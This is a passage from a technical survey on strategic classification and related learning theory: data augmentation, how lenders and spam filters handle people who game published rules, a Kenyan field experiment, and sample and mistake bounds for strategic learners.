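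A learner that also turns the test picture upside down makes no mistakes here, even without training data. No rule in H accepts both versions of a picture, so the only label a rule can give to both is "reject". The general version uses only labellings that are the same for every version of each training and test example. It then predicts a label from these using the one-inclusion graph, a prediction method from 1994. The number of training examples it needs is optimal up to a factor of ln(1/δ) and depends on the VC dimension of orbits, which counts only rules that give every version of an example the same label. That dimension is 0 for the 200 pictures and 100 for the rotated ones, so augmentation was already close to optimal for the rotations. The theorem doesn't cover the simpler practice of averaging a network's predictions over rotated copies of the test picture.

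In the relaxed realizable setting, augmentation can do worse than ordinary ERM. Suppose every natural photograph of a land bird has land in the background, every one of a water bird has water, and the transformation swaps the background. H contains only two rules. One labels every bird on water a water bird, and the other labels it a land bird. Ordinary ERM needs one photograph to find the right rule. After augmentation, every bird appears once on land and once on water, so each rule is right about half the copies and ERM has no basis for choosing between them. A learner that sees only the augmented data can do little except memorise individual photographs, so the number of examples it needs grows with the number of distinct photographs.

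The background was a reliable clue in natural photographs, and augmentation destroyed it. A learner can avoid losing the clue by keeping track of which examples are natural. Shao and colleagues gave algorithms that do this and need as many examples as the best possible learner, up to logarithmic factors. If k is the VC dimension across orbits, this number is of order k/ε in the relaxed realizable setting and k/ε² in the agnostic one.

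These results don't directly apply to adversarial training. Small pixel changes don't form a group, since enough of them in sequence can turn any picture into any other. Even with rotations, developers have to check that the label is still correct, because a 6 turned upside down is a 9. *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) warns that aggressive shifts and some rotations can produce examples that harm learning.

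Adding every rotated copy is also impossible when a picture can rotate by any angle. *Data Augmentation* (2026) shows that using only some of the transformations can give the same statistical benefit as using all of them, although the resulting rule is only approximately invariant. If H is flexible enough, exact invariance through augmentation requires averaging over the whole group of transformations.

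## Strategic classification: people who adapt to a published rule

People other than loan applicants also change what they report to get a favourable decision. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a study of a census that added a question about flat-screen televisions. In a follow-up survey, people under-reported owning one by 16% to appear less wealthy. Researchers in strategic classification look for rules that stay accurate when people respond like this. The changes in this section are all gaming, meaning they alter a person's features but not the outcome the lender wants to predict.

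### Raising the bar

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, modelled an email provider that commits to a spam filter and senders who then rewrite their messages to get past it. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, gave the version that most later work builds on. In lending terms, it goes like this:

1. The lender publishes a rule f, which accepts or refuses every possible set of features.
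2. A person with features x can change them to y at a cost c(x, y), and acceptance is worth V. Anyone whom f already accepts stays put. Anyone else finds the cheapest y that f accepts, and moves there if it costs less than V.
3. The lender's decision counts as correct if it matches h(x), the true label of the person's original features.

If Δ(x) is the person's best response, the lender wants the rule f that maximizes the probability that f(Δ(x)) = h(x). Hardt and colleagues call this maximum probability the strategic maximum.

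Suppose borrowers with credit scores of at least 600 repay and everyone else defaults. Anyone can add up to 40 points for less than the loan is worth, but the extra points don't make them more likely to repay. ERM on records from before borrowers adapted picks a cut-off of 600. Once the lender publishes it, everyone who starts at 560 or above gets a loan, and those who start between 560 and 599 default. If the lender publishes 640 instead, only people who start at 600 or above can reach it, so the lender approves exactly the borrowers who repay. However, those who start between 600 and 639 now have to pay for points they didn't need before.

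The same correction works with many features. In one version of Brückner and Scheffer's model, senders are penalized for the squared distance by which they change a message and gain in proportion to the fall in its spam score. Every message's score then falls by the same amount, and the provider moves its threshold to compensate.

### What a change costs

How much accuracy the lender can recover depends on the cost function. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) describes two main families of cost functions.

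A separable cost function assigns a cost to each state, regardless of how a person got there. In the simplest form, if g(x) is the cost of having features x, then moving from x to y costs max(0, g(y) − g(x)). Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that selects pupils partly by the number of books in their parents' home, which is a good predictor of success at school. Parents with 50 books can reach 100 by buying 50 more, and can throw books away for free.

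With such costs, the lender's choice of rule comes down to a single number. Under any rule, everyone within V of the price of the cheapest accepted form will move to that form, so the people who end up accepted are exactly those whose g(x) exceeds some level. The algorithm of Hardt and colleagues tries each level that makes a difference on past records, counts the errors that would remain after everyone had responded, and publishes the best level plus V. In the example, it finds 600 and publishes 640. The algorithm runs fast even when h is too complicated for any efficient algorithm to learn from honest data.

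Its result is close to the strategic maximum, but that maximum can be low. If only books cost money, and success at school depends only on a hobby that anyone can claim to have, the school can do no better than admit everybody or nobody.

*Strategic Classification* treats separable costs as natural, but *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that they allow movement between any two sets of features at zero cost in at least one direction. For example, if one applicant has a high income and no savings and another has a low income and large savings, separable costs imply that at least one of them could match the other's finances at zero cost.

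Norm-based costs depend instead on the distance moved, for example δ·‖x − y‖, so changes in either direction have a cost. If the true rule is linear, the lender can still restore perfect accuracy by shifting the boundary by the maximum distance people are willing to move.

For general costs, Hardt and colleagues proved that finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, even if the costs behave like ordinary distances and the lender knows everybody's true label. Accepting one form lets in everyone who can reach it, so the lender can't judge forms one at a time. The theorem applies to rules whose gap from the optimum shrinks as the population grows, so it doesn't rule out a fast algorithm that always comes within a fixed gap, such as 1%. Any cost function on a finite set of forms is the minimum of some number k of separable ones, and an extension of the algorithm takes on the order of m^k steps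 for m records. With 1,000 records, that is a million steps for k = 2 and 10^15 for k = 5. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) also considers a less ambitious target, a strategic local optimum.

### Applicants compared with attackers

An attacker who alters inputs to cause errors also moves after seeing the rule, so we can compare the two cases exactly. In strategic classification, the perturbation set U(x) contains x and every form that a person with features x can submit for less than V.

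For someone who would default, the rule is wrong under both models if it accepts at least one form in U(x). For someone who would repay, an attacker can force an error if the rule refuses at least one form in U(x), but an applicant who wants the loan suffers an error only if the rule refuses every form. A guarantee against attackers therefore also covers applicants.

The difference can be large. Suppose equal numbers of people have each credit score, and an attacker can move any score up or down by as much as 40 points. As in the earlier 10-point example, some defaulters and repayers can then look identical, and every rule misclassifies at least 80 scores' worth of people. If applicants can instead add 40 points to their own scores, a cut-off of 640 classifies everyone correctly, but only because good borrowers raise their scores too. If those between 600 and 639 didn't, the lender would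 refuse them all.

Spam filtering offers some evidence that the distinction matters in practice. Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on 400 messages from the oldest part of each of four email collections, then tested them on later mail. Across 80 comparisons, a filter built on the assumption that senders want their mail delivered did significantly better than a standard support vector machine in 69 and worse in 6. Compared with a filter built on the assumption that senders want to cause errors, it did better in 48 and worse in 9. The advantage over standard methods shrank with more training data, and it was negligible on a collection that covered only about three months, which gave spammers little time to adapt.

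When changes were easiest to make, the model also predicted that senders would add or delete about 32 words per spam message but only about 3 per legitimate one, even though both were equally easy to change. A filter already lets most legitimate mail through, so the people who send it have little to gain from changing it.

### A field experiment in Kenya

These spam results come from stored messages, so they can't show how people would respond to a new rule. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) ran what they believe is the first field test of a rule designed to anticipate gaming. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded over 1,000 features of how each person used their phone. The app imitated popular apps that use phone data to decide on small loans. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending,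 so the app made weekly payments based on what it inferred about each person.

The experiment had three kinds of week:

- **Control weeks:** everyone who uploaded their data got a flat payment, which showed how people normally used their phones.
- **Simple weeks:** the app paid (or deducted) a random amount for a single behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings, about 12 US cents, for each incoming call.
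- **Complex weeks:** the app offered up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that the person was, for example, a high earner. Some people saw only that message. Others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed what they would earn.

Björkegren and colleagues used the simple weeks to estimate how much it costs people to change each behaviour. Suppose a rule pays β cents per unit of some behaviour, and changing that behaviour by d units costs ½·c·d² cents. A person then gains βd − ½·c·d², which is largest when d = β/c. The estimates of c were 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call. At one cent each, a person gains most by sending about 29 extra texts a week or making about two extra calls. Incoming messages were harder to change than outgoing ones, and average call length stayed almost the same.

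The standard rule was a LASSO regression, which keeps only the most useful features, here at most three. It used the weights that would have predicted best in the control weeks. The robust rule used the weights that would predict best after everyone had shifted their behaviour by β/c, allowing for some people being better at this than others. For income, the standard rule paid 0.63 cents per outgoing call, deducted 0.40 cents per outgoing text and added 0.07 cents per incoming text. The robust rule kept most of the weight on calls, cut the deduction for outgoing texts to 0.11 cents, and replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which are somewhat harder to change.

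When people could see the formula, 75.4% of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the direction it rewarded, compared with 38.5% when they knew only the target. People who tried to look like high earners without seeing the formula made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, the opposite of what it rewarded, though these averages could be due to chance.

The table shows the typical (root mean squared) difference between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them, averaged over all targets.

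| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Formula shown | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When people were shown the formula, the standard rule's error rose by 23%. When the researchers also switched to the robust rule, the increase was only 9.3%. The 51-cent gap between the two published rules was statistically significant (p = 0.021). For income alone, the gap was 19 cents and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495).

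The gain may be larger than a typical lender would see. In an online appendix from August 2026, Björkegren and colleagues explain that they picked targets partly because the two rules differed enough on them, which favours targets that are sensitive to gaming. Phone use also predicted some of the targets poorly. It explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so paying everyone the same amount would have been almost as accurate, and gaming could reduce accuracy only slightly.

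### When people don't respond as expected

A cut-off of 640 is right only if people behave as the model predicts. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) considers three ways psychologists have found that they don't: people weigh losses more heavily than gains, judge outcomes against a personal reference point, and exaggerate small probabilities.

Suppose applicants weigh the cost of points twice as heavily as the model assumes, so they will add only 20. The cut-off of 640 then wrongly refuses everyone who starts between 600 and 619. Lv and colleagues call this over-defence. Under-defence is the opposite case, in which people do more than the model expects. An applicant at 590 who is very afraid of rejection might buy 50 points, although they cost more than the loan is worth, and the lender would approve someone who will default. Lv and colleagues prove that either mismatch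 reduces accuracy if it affects enough people near the boundary. The proofs don't show how common such people are.

The Kenyan results suggest that over-defence is the more likely problem. Björkegren and colleagues' model predicted that publishing the standard rule would raise its error to $7.78, but the actual error was $4.64, so people gamed it much less than expected. The robust rule's predicted error of $4.02 was close to the actual $4.13, probably because the rule relies less on easily changed behaviour, so mistakes in predicting that behaviour matter less. Participants also responded less to deductions than to rewards. Loss aversion would suggest the reverse, although people can't cut their texts below zero, which limits how much they can respond to a deduction.

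People also differ in how easily they can change their behaviour. If half the applicants can add 40 points to their scores and the other half can't add any, no cut-off restores accuracy. At 600, the lender approves half of the defaulters between 560 and 599, and at 640, it refuses half of the repayers between 600 and 639. With equal numbers of applicants at each score, every cut-off from 600 to 640 produces the same total number of errors. In Kenya, a person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change behaviour as a person at the 10th.

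Rough knowledge of the costs may be enough to help. Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm on 7,076 reviews from a Brazilian website, half of them spam, using costs they had guessed. They simulated spammers whose true costs were different, and the algorithm beat a standard support vector machine even when the spammers changed little. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to payments. The guesses correlated only weakly (0.30) with the measured costs. In simulations of a published income rule, using these guesses still reduced the error from $3.88 to $3.64, while the measured costs reduced it to $3.59. For a rule that predicted intelligence, the guesses made no real difference.

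The model also assumes that each person decides alone, but the Kenyan data give reason to doubt this. When the app paid for missed incoming calls, people sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them. Two friends could presumably raise each other's counts with little effort. People can also share methods. If somebody posts an easy way to gain another 40 points, everyone can add 80 in total, and a cut-off of 640 again admits people who started at 560 or above.

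Imitation can hurt the lender in another way. Suppose a borrower with a score of 610 doesn't know that the cut-off is 640, but has a friend who got a loan with 660. The borrower could raise their score by the 30 points needed, but not by the 50 it would take to match the friend. So the borrower gives up, and the lender loses a good customer.

### Learning over time

Many companies retrain on recent data instead of modelling how people will respond, and expect the rule to catch up. Suppose the lender starts with a cut-off of 600 and retrains every year on the scores that applicants submit, again with equal numbers at each original score. In the first year, everyone who started between 560 and 599 submits exactly 600, so 40 out of every 41 people at that score default. The retrained cut-off is 601. People respond to that, and the cut-off rises by a point a year until it reaches 620. The people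 who now submit 620 started between 580 and 620, and 21 out of 41 of them repay, so retraining no longer raises the cut-off. The lender keeps approving defaulters who start between 580 and 599, although jumping to 640 would end the errors.

Retraining can also fail to settle on a stable rule. In a three-feature simulation that Björkegren and colleagues chose to show how much damage gaming can do, retraining alternated between two kinds of rule. Its squared error never fell below 1,000, while a robust rule kept the error under 7. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, retraining nearly matched the robust rule after about four rounds, then got worse. The rule for predicting intelligence ended up less accurate than it would have been without any retraining.

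A lender that updates its rule can instead account for people's responses at every step. Podimata describes the usual measure of performance in this setting, Stackelberg regret, which is the lender's total loss minus that of the best single rule it could have kept throughout. The single rule's loss is measured on how people would have responded to it, because a rule that looks perfect on the forms they actually submitted might do badly once they had adapted to it.

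Applicants can learn a rule even when nobody tells them what it is. Björkegren and colleagues recount a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who spent several months testing a phone-based lender with 30 SIM cards. After working out what the algorithm rewarded, the fraudster took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

### Keeping the rule secret

Lenders often keep their rules secret to prevent gaming, and the Kenyan results partly support this practice. The standard rule had an error of $3.78 with its formula hidden, lower than the robust rule's $4.13 with its formula shown. Anticipating gaming reduced the error that publication added but did not eliminate it. Secrecy can also discourage risk-averse people from making changes, because they would have to spend money or effort on changes that may not count.

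Hardt and colleagues reply that secrecy isn't a robust solution, since rules leak and outsiders can infer them from decisions, as the SIM-card fraudster did. The Kenyan experiment didn't test how long a secret would last, because each challenge ran for a week and the researchers never gave anyone a hidden rule for a target after that person had seen its formula. A lender that relies on secrecy may therefore do well for months and then lose a lot of money at once.

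Applicants may also have a right to an explanation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems. Openness also has a practical benefit, because secrecy keeps even honest applicants from knowing what they need to qualify. If the lender sets a cut-off of 640 and tells nobody, a borrower at 610 doesn't know they need another 30 points. To choose a good secret cut-off, the lender has to know what people believe about it, and Podimata reports that researchers have not settled on a standard model of such beliefs.

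A lender can also publish its whole rule and still weaken the incentive to game it. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) considers rules that give a probability of acceptance for each set of features. Suppose each point costs one fortieth of what the loan is worth, and the probability of approval rises evenly from 0 at a score of 580 to 1 at 620. One more point then raises an applicant's chance by one fortieth, which is worth exactly what the point costs, so nobody gains by buying any. The lender misjudges about a quarter of the people between 580 and 620, which is a quarter of the errors it would make with a published cut-off of 600. A cut-off of 640 would also avoid those errors, but good borrowers with scores below 640 would have to buy points.

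## How much data it takes to learn from people who adapt

A lender can safely publish a cut-off of 640 only if it already knows that people whose original scores are 600 or more repay. It usually has to learn this from past records, and people's ability to change their scores can affect how many records it needs.

Let U(x) again be the set of forms that a person with features x can submit, including x itself. If the lender publishes a rule h, this person gets the loan whenever h accepts at least one form in U(x). The induced rule describes that outcome in terms of the person's original features:

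h̄(x) = 1 if h(z) = 1 for some z in U(x), and 0 otherwise.

When everyone can add 40 points, publishing a cut-off of 640 induces a cut-off of 600. A lender that knows U and has records of people's original features can run ERM on the induced rules and publish the h whose h̄ makes the fewest errors. The usual sample-size formula applies, but d is now the VC dimension of the class of induced rules, which *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* named the strategic VC dimension.

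Shifting every cut-off by 40 points gives the same set of cut-offs, so the dimension is still 1. *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) proves that for other classes the dimension can fall, even from infinity to 0. Suppose scores can be any real number, every rule in H accepts all multiples of 10, and H contains every possible choice for the scores in between. Anyone who can add up to 10 points can reach a multiple of 10, so every induced rule accepts everybody. The lender has nothing to learn, but only because it cannot refuse anyone.

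### An easy class that becomes impossible to learn

Movement can also make an easy class unlearnable. Filmus and colleagues constructed an example in which people are points on a line and can move a fixed distance in either direction. Earlier examples needed movements that differed from person to person.

The class has one rule for each set S of whole numbers from 1 to n. Let x_S be the sum of 10^(−j) over all j in S. The rule for S accepts only the points i + x_S with i in S. Here are three of the eight rules for n = 3.

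| S | x_S | Accepted points |
|---|---|---|
| {2} | 0.01 | 2.01 |
| {1, 3} | 0.101 | 1.101 and 3.101 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 0.111 | 1.111, 2.111 and 3.111 |

The digits after the decimal point encode S, so no two rules accept the same point. The VC dimension is therefore 1, for the same reason as with the hidden flaws in robust learning.

Now suppose three people start at 1⅓, 2⅓ and 3⅓, and each can move by up to 1/3. The person at 2⅓ can reach everything from 2 to 2⅔, which includes every accepted point that begins with 2 and none that begins with 1 or 3. So the rule for S ends up accepting this person exactly when S contains 2, and the same is true of the other two people and their numbers. Since every set S has its own rule, the induced rules can label the three people in all eight ways. For general n, the strategic VC dimension is n.

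Filmus and colleagues then placed copies of this construction side by side along the line, for every n and every scale of movement. This gives a single class with VC dimension 1 whose strategic VC dimension is infinite however far people can move, so no number of records is enough to learn it. A majority vote could get round the problem with the hidden flaws, but it doesn't help here. Any pattern of labels is possible among the people in the example, so the lender can't use the labels in its records to infer anyone else's, whatever rule it publishes.

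No lender would use rules like these, but they can be simple. In another of Filmus and colleagues' examples, a single whole number a determines each rule. The rule accepts y plus the fractional part of √2·a·y for every whole number y except 0.

### Two ways to keep learning possible

One solution is to limit how many options each person has. A manipulation graph has a node for every possible form and an arrow from x to z if a person with features x can submit z. In *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024) assume that at most k arrows leave any node. They prove that if H has VC dimension d, the strategic VC dimension is at most of order d·log(kd).

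A counting argument gives a bound of this kind. Between them, n people can submit at most n(k + 1) different forms, counting their original ones. A class with VC dimension d can label N points in at most (eN/d)^d ways, and the labels of the forms determine who gets a loan. If the induced rules can label n people in all 2^n ways, then

2^n ≤ (en(k + 1)/d)^d.

Suppose the lender uses linear rules (d = 11) and each applicant can take one of ten actions, such as closing a card or moving savings between accounts. The inequality fails once n exceeds 86, so the strategic VC dimension is at most 86. The number of samples the lender needs rises from 1,400 to at most about 8,900, times the usual constant.

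Some dependence on k is unavoidable. Suppose three people each have k = 8 alternative forms that nobody else can submit, numbered 0 to 7. Rule j accepts form j of the first person if the first binary digit of j is 1, of the second person if the second digit is 1, and of the third person if the third digit is 1. For example, rule 5 (101 in binary) accepts form 5 of the first and third people. No two rules accept the same form, so the VC dimension is 1, yet the induced rules label the three people in all eight ways. In general, this construction gives a strategic VC dimension of log2(k).

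Real applicants often have infinitely many options, since they can pay off any part of a debt. For such cases, Filmus and colleagues require rules and movements to be defined by formulas that use only arithmetic, exponentials, logarithms, comparisons, logical connectives and the phrases "for some number" and "for every number". Linear rules, decision trees with polynomial tests, and neural networks of a fixed size with common activation functions qualify. So do most standard distances, and a formula can let richer applicants move farther.

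The restriction works because an induced rule accepts x if, for some z, x can reach z and h accepts z. If formulas of the permitted kind define both conditions, they also define the induced rule, without any new parameters. A set of numbers defined in this way always consists of finitely many points and intervals, which rules out the endless repetition in the counterexample. (Adding the sine function would allow it again.) If p parameters determine each rule in H, ERM on the induced rules needs on the order of

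(p·ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ) + K) / ε

records, where K depends on H and on how people can move.

The proof guarantees that a finite sample is enough, but it gives the lender no way to calculate K and so no way to know how large the sample must be. Filmus and colleagues give explicit bounds for more restricted formulas. If the formulas use only polynomials, without phrases like "for some number" or "for every number", the strategic VC dimension is at most of order p²·l·log D, where l is the number of features and D measures the complexity of the formulas. For linear rules with ten features, this is 1,210·log D, which is far too pessimistic.

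Linear rules are much easier to learn than that if everyone can move the same distance. The induced rule's boundary is then the published boundary shifted by that distance, so the induced class is still the class of linear rules. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* proves more generally that, in its model, the strategic VC dimension of linear rules never exceeds their ordinary VC dimension. The lender's sample size stays at 1,400 times a constant.

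A lender may also want to avoid tempting people to change their features at all. Under a linear rule, the people who are tempted form a band just below the boundary. According to *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification* (2022), the class of such bands has a VC dimension of at most 2n + 2 for n features, or 22 for ten, so a moderate number of records is also enough to estimate what share of people a rule would tempt.

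These guarantees depend on people's changes only gaming the classifier, leaving their true outcomes the same. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) proves that a finite strategic VC dimension no longer guarantees learnability when the changes also improve those outcomes.

### When the lender doesn't know how far people can move

In the Kenyan experiment, some people found it twice as easy as others to change their behaviour, and a lender would not know in advance who they were. In *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation*, Shao, Blum and Montasser (2023) model this by giving each applicant a personal radius and letting them submit any form within that distance of the original. The lender knows how to measure distances but never sees anyone's radius. It publishes a new rule for each applicant, and some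 rule in H would classify everyone correctly after they had responded to it.

If the lender sees the applicant's original form before choosing a rule, it can use a version of Halving. It calculates how far this applicant would have to move to satisfy each remaining rule, then publishes the rule with the median distance, say 30 points. There are two possible mistakes:

- **The rule refuses someone who would have repaid.** This person can't move 30 points, so every rule that required 30 or more would also have refused them. The lender removes all those rules.
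- **The rule accepts someone who defaults.** This person can move at least as far as the rule required, so every rule that required 30 points or fewer would also have accepted them. The lender removes those instead.

Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining rules, so with 1,024 rules the lender makes at most ten mistakes. The lender can use the distances to work out what would have happened under rules it never published.

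The method fails if the lender has to publish a rule before it sees the form, because it can't tell which rule is the median one. Shao and colleagues show how bad this can be with an example that translates easily into lending. Each applicant holds one of 1,024 certificates or none, and each rule in H accepts only the holders of one particular certificate. Getting a first certificate takes one unit of effort, and exchanging it for another takes two. An adversary looks at the lender's rule and chooses the next applicant accordingly:

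- If the rule accepts nobody, the applicant has no certificate, could get any one of them, and would repay.
- If the rule accepts people without certificates, the applicant has none, can't get one, and will default.
- If the rule accepts only people with certain certificates, the applicant already holds one of those, can't exchange it, and will default.

The lender is wrong every time. When the applicant has no certificate, every rule in H would have been right, so the lender can't eliminate any of them. When the applicant has a certificate, the lender can eliminate only the rule that accepts it. The adversary can therefore force 1,023 mistakes. If the lender had seen each applicant's certificate before publishing a rule, it could have required a different one.

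Choosing the rule at random delays the mistakes but doesn't prevent them. Shao and colleagues prove that an adversary who knows the probability of each rule, but not which one the lender will draw, can still force 1,023 mistakes, though this takes on the order of 1,024² applicants, or about a million, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The lender can do better if applicants are independent draws from one distribution and mistakes during training don't count. This table gives orders of magnitude for 1,024 rules, without constants or minor logarithmic factors.

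| What the lender sees | Worst-case mistakes online | Applicants needed for 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| Original form before choosing a rule, submitted form afterwards | 10 | 1,000 |
| Both forms, but only afterwards | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Only the submitted form | 1,000 | Unknown, but 100,000 if it learns only from mistakes |
| Neither form | 1,000 | 100,000 |

The lender can manage with 10,000 applicants only if it is willing to use a rule that is not in H. The algorithm from Shao and colleagues picks two rules from H and accepts anyone either rule would accept. A learner that has to return a single rule from H can need 100,000 applicants.

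All of this assumes that people can move equally far in every direction. If each person can have any set of reachable forms, the lender may need about 100,000 applicants and make about 1,000 mistakes even when it sees both forms. The lender can no longer order the rules by distance, so it learns little about the other rules from the outcome under one. In Shao and colleagues' proof, every applicant starts with the same form, so seeing that form doesn't help the lender.

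Knowing something about people's options can avoid this problem. Cohen and colleagues assume that the lender has a list of candidate manipulation graphs, one of which is right. For each applicant in training, the lender publishes a rule that accepts every form except the applicant's current one, and the applicant moves to a random reachable form. Many graphs may fit these moves, including one in which everyone can reach every form. From the pairs of graph and rule that fit all the data, the learner therefore picks the one whose graph gives the applicants the fewest options. With m candidate graphs, this takes on the order of (d·log k + k·log m)/ε applicants, ignoring minor logarithmic factors. For linear rules, ten options per person, 1,024 graphs and 1% error, that is about 14,000 applicants.

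### What randomness gains online

Even when the lender knows the manipulation graph, it learns less from wrongly refusing an applicant than from wrongly accepting one. If it accepts a form and the applicant defaults, it learns that the right rule must refuse that form. If it refuses someone who would have repaid, it learns only that the right rule must accept at least one of the k + 1 forms available to that person, not which one.

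Cohen and colleagues' algorithm handles this by keeping a weighted collection of ordinary online learners. After a wrong refusal, it splits each learner that would have made the same mistake into up to k + 1 copies and trains each copy to accept a different one of those forms. It makes at most on the order of d·k·log k mistakes, where d is now the Littlestone dimension. They also prove that an adversary can force any deterministic learner to make d(k − 1) mistakes. If the lender sees each original form before choosing its rule, the best bound is of order d·log k. *Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (2024) extends Littlestone's exact description of the best mistake bound to strategic applicants.

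In ordinary online learning with a perfect rule in H, randomness does not improve the order of the mistake bound. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, show that it can help with strategic applicants, but only for a while. For each applicant, their algorithm for finite classes does one of two things:

1. With a small probability q, it announces that it will accept everybody. Nobody then has a reason to move, so the lender sees the applicant's original form and removes every rule that would have been wrong.
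2. Otherwise, it publishes one of the remaining rules at random.

Suppose a share s of the remaining rules would be wrong about the next applicant. A rule picked at random from them errs with probability s, while accepting everybody lets the lender remove that share of the rules. If s is small, the lender is unlikely to make a mistake, and if s is large, it may be able to remove many rules at once. With n rules and T applicants, the best q is about √(ln n/T), and the expected number of mistakes is at most about 2√(T·ln n).

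For 1,024 rules and 10,000 applicants, that is about 530 mistakes, whereas an adversary can force a deterministic learner to make about 1,000. The drawback is that the lender approves about 260 people without assessing them, and the 530 mistakes include those among them who default.

The advantage disappears in the long run. In Hutton and colleagues' lower bound, a defaulter can obtain every certificate except one, so only the rule that demands that certificate refuses them. The lender has to guess which certificate it is, and each wrong guess eliminates one rule. Accepting everybody would reveal the answer, so the adversary watches the lender's probabilities. If the lender becomes too likely to accept everybody, the adversary instead sends a defaulter whom every rule in H refuses, and the lender learns nothing. After about n² applicants, or about a million for 1,024 rules, even a randomised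 learner must make on the order of n mistakes.

Randomness has a more lasting benefit when no rule in H is perfect and performance is measured by Stackelberg regret. Hutton and colleagues reduced the best known bound from order T^(3/4)·(log(Tn))^(1/4) to √(T·log n), which is the best possible rate even when nobody adapts. For a million applicants and 1,024 rules, the old bound is about 67,000 and the new one about 2,600, ignoring constants.

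The earlier algorithm updated its assessment of the rules only after accepting everybody. Hutton and colleagues' algorithm also updates after every refusal. People change their form only if doing so gets them accepted, so anyone the lender refuses must have submitted their original form. From that form and the true outcome, the lender can calculate how every rule in H would have done.

The improved bound requires the lender to sometimes use a rule that accepts everybody, even if that rule is not in H, because a learner that uses only rules from H can make about 1,000 more mistakes in this example. The lender must also announce which rule it has drawn before the applicant responds. If applicants know only the probabilities, regret can grow in proportion to T.

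### Asking only about people who were refused

Because refused forms are truthful, they are also useful when labels are expensive. In active learning, the learner sees many unlabelled examples and chooses which ones to have labelled. *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (Balcan and Beyhaghi, 2025) applies this approach to strategic applicants by adapting the Perceptron, an algorithm that adjusts the weights of a linear rule after mistakes. The standard Perceptron can cycle through the same weights forever when applicants change their features in response to the rule, even if a perfect rule exists.

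Suppose acceptance is worth 1 and moving costs c per unit of distance, so nobody moves farther than 1/c. The learner has a weight vector w of length 1 and proceeds as follows:

1. Accept a submitted form x if w·x is at least 1/c. People whose original features z give w·z between 0 and 1/c will move just far enough to qualify, so the rule accepts exactly those with w·z ≥ 0.
2. Request no labels for accepted people. Many of them have moved to the boundary, and their forms don't show how far they came.
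3. Among the refused, request labels only for people in a narrow band of directions near the boundary.
4. If one of these people should have been accepted, change w so that the rule would now accept them.
5. After a set number of labels, narrow the band and repeat.

Each round halves the maximum angle between w and the best rule, so seven rounds are enough for an error of 1%. The method needs on the order of d·ln(1/ε) labels, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features and ε is the target error. For ten features and 1% error, d·ln(1/ε) is 46, compared with 1,000 for d/ε, the usual order without active learning. The learner still needs to see on the order of d/ε people without labels. The method tolerates some wrong labels, as long as their share is smaller than ε by a logarithmic factor.

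Balcan and Beyhaghi can ignore accepted people because they assume original features are spread evenly over a ball centred on the origin. Every person then has a mirror image on the other side of the boundary, and a mistake about one is as informative as a mistake about the other. The guarantees still hold, with worse constants, if some directions are more common than others by at most a constant factor. The features of real applicants may be much less symmetric.

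Another difficulty for lenders is that they normally learn about repayment only from people who got a loan, which affects the online algorithms too. The active method is better suited to hiring or university admissions, where an expert can examine a rejected application more closely.

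## Gaming, real improvement, and who bears the cost

A borrower who raises their credit score by 40 points may have become more likely to repay, for example by paying off an expensive debt, or their risk may be unchanged, which is what strategic classification usually assumes. A lender that treats every change as gaming will refuse some people who have improved and miss the chance to encourage others to improve.

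### Causes and proxies

A feature is causal if changing it changes the outcome, and a proxy if it is only associated with the outcome. In Podimata's example, the number of credit cards a person has is a proxy, because opening another card doesn't make anyone more creditworthy. In education, knowledge is causal and an exam score is a proxy for it. Studying increases knowledge, which improves both the score and later performance, while test tricks raise only the score.

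Records alone often can't show which features are causal. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, give the example of an employer who notices that good engineers contribute more to open-source software. Contributing may make people more skilled, or skilled people may contribute more. Both explanations fit the same records, but rewarding contributions produces better engineers only if contributing makes people more skilled.

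Miller and colleagues measure the improvement a rule produces as the average outcome after people respond to it, minus the average outcome before. The rule encourages improvement if the difference is positive, and gaming otherwise.

Retaking an exam after tutoring is a harder case. Suppose an applicant scores 60, hires a tutor and then scores 72. Of the 12 extra points, 3 come from knowledge, 5 from learning how examiners set questions, and 4 from better luck on the day. By the definition above this is improvement, because the applicant knows more. But a college that attributes all 12 points to knowledge is wrong about 9 of them. A change can therefore count as improvement even if the scores are no longer accurate.

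Retaking a test can also raise scores without any learning. If luck has a standard deviation of 5 points, the better of two attempts is on average 2.8 points higher than a single attempt. To find out what tutoring does, the college would have to compare the later grades of similar applicants with and without tutoring.

Miller and colleagues show that a rule that uses only proxies can still encourage improvement if the easiest way to raise the proxy is to change its cause. For example, an exam encourages learning if it is hard to pass without knowing the material. The college therefore needs to know how hard each way of raising the score is, as well as which features are causal.

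### Why rewarding improvement takes causal knowledge

Miller and colleagues argue that any general method for designing rules that reward improvement must solve a causal inference problem. The argument goes like this:

1. People can change an outcome only by changing one of its causes.
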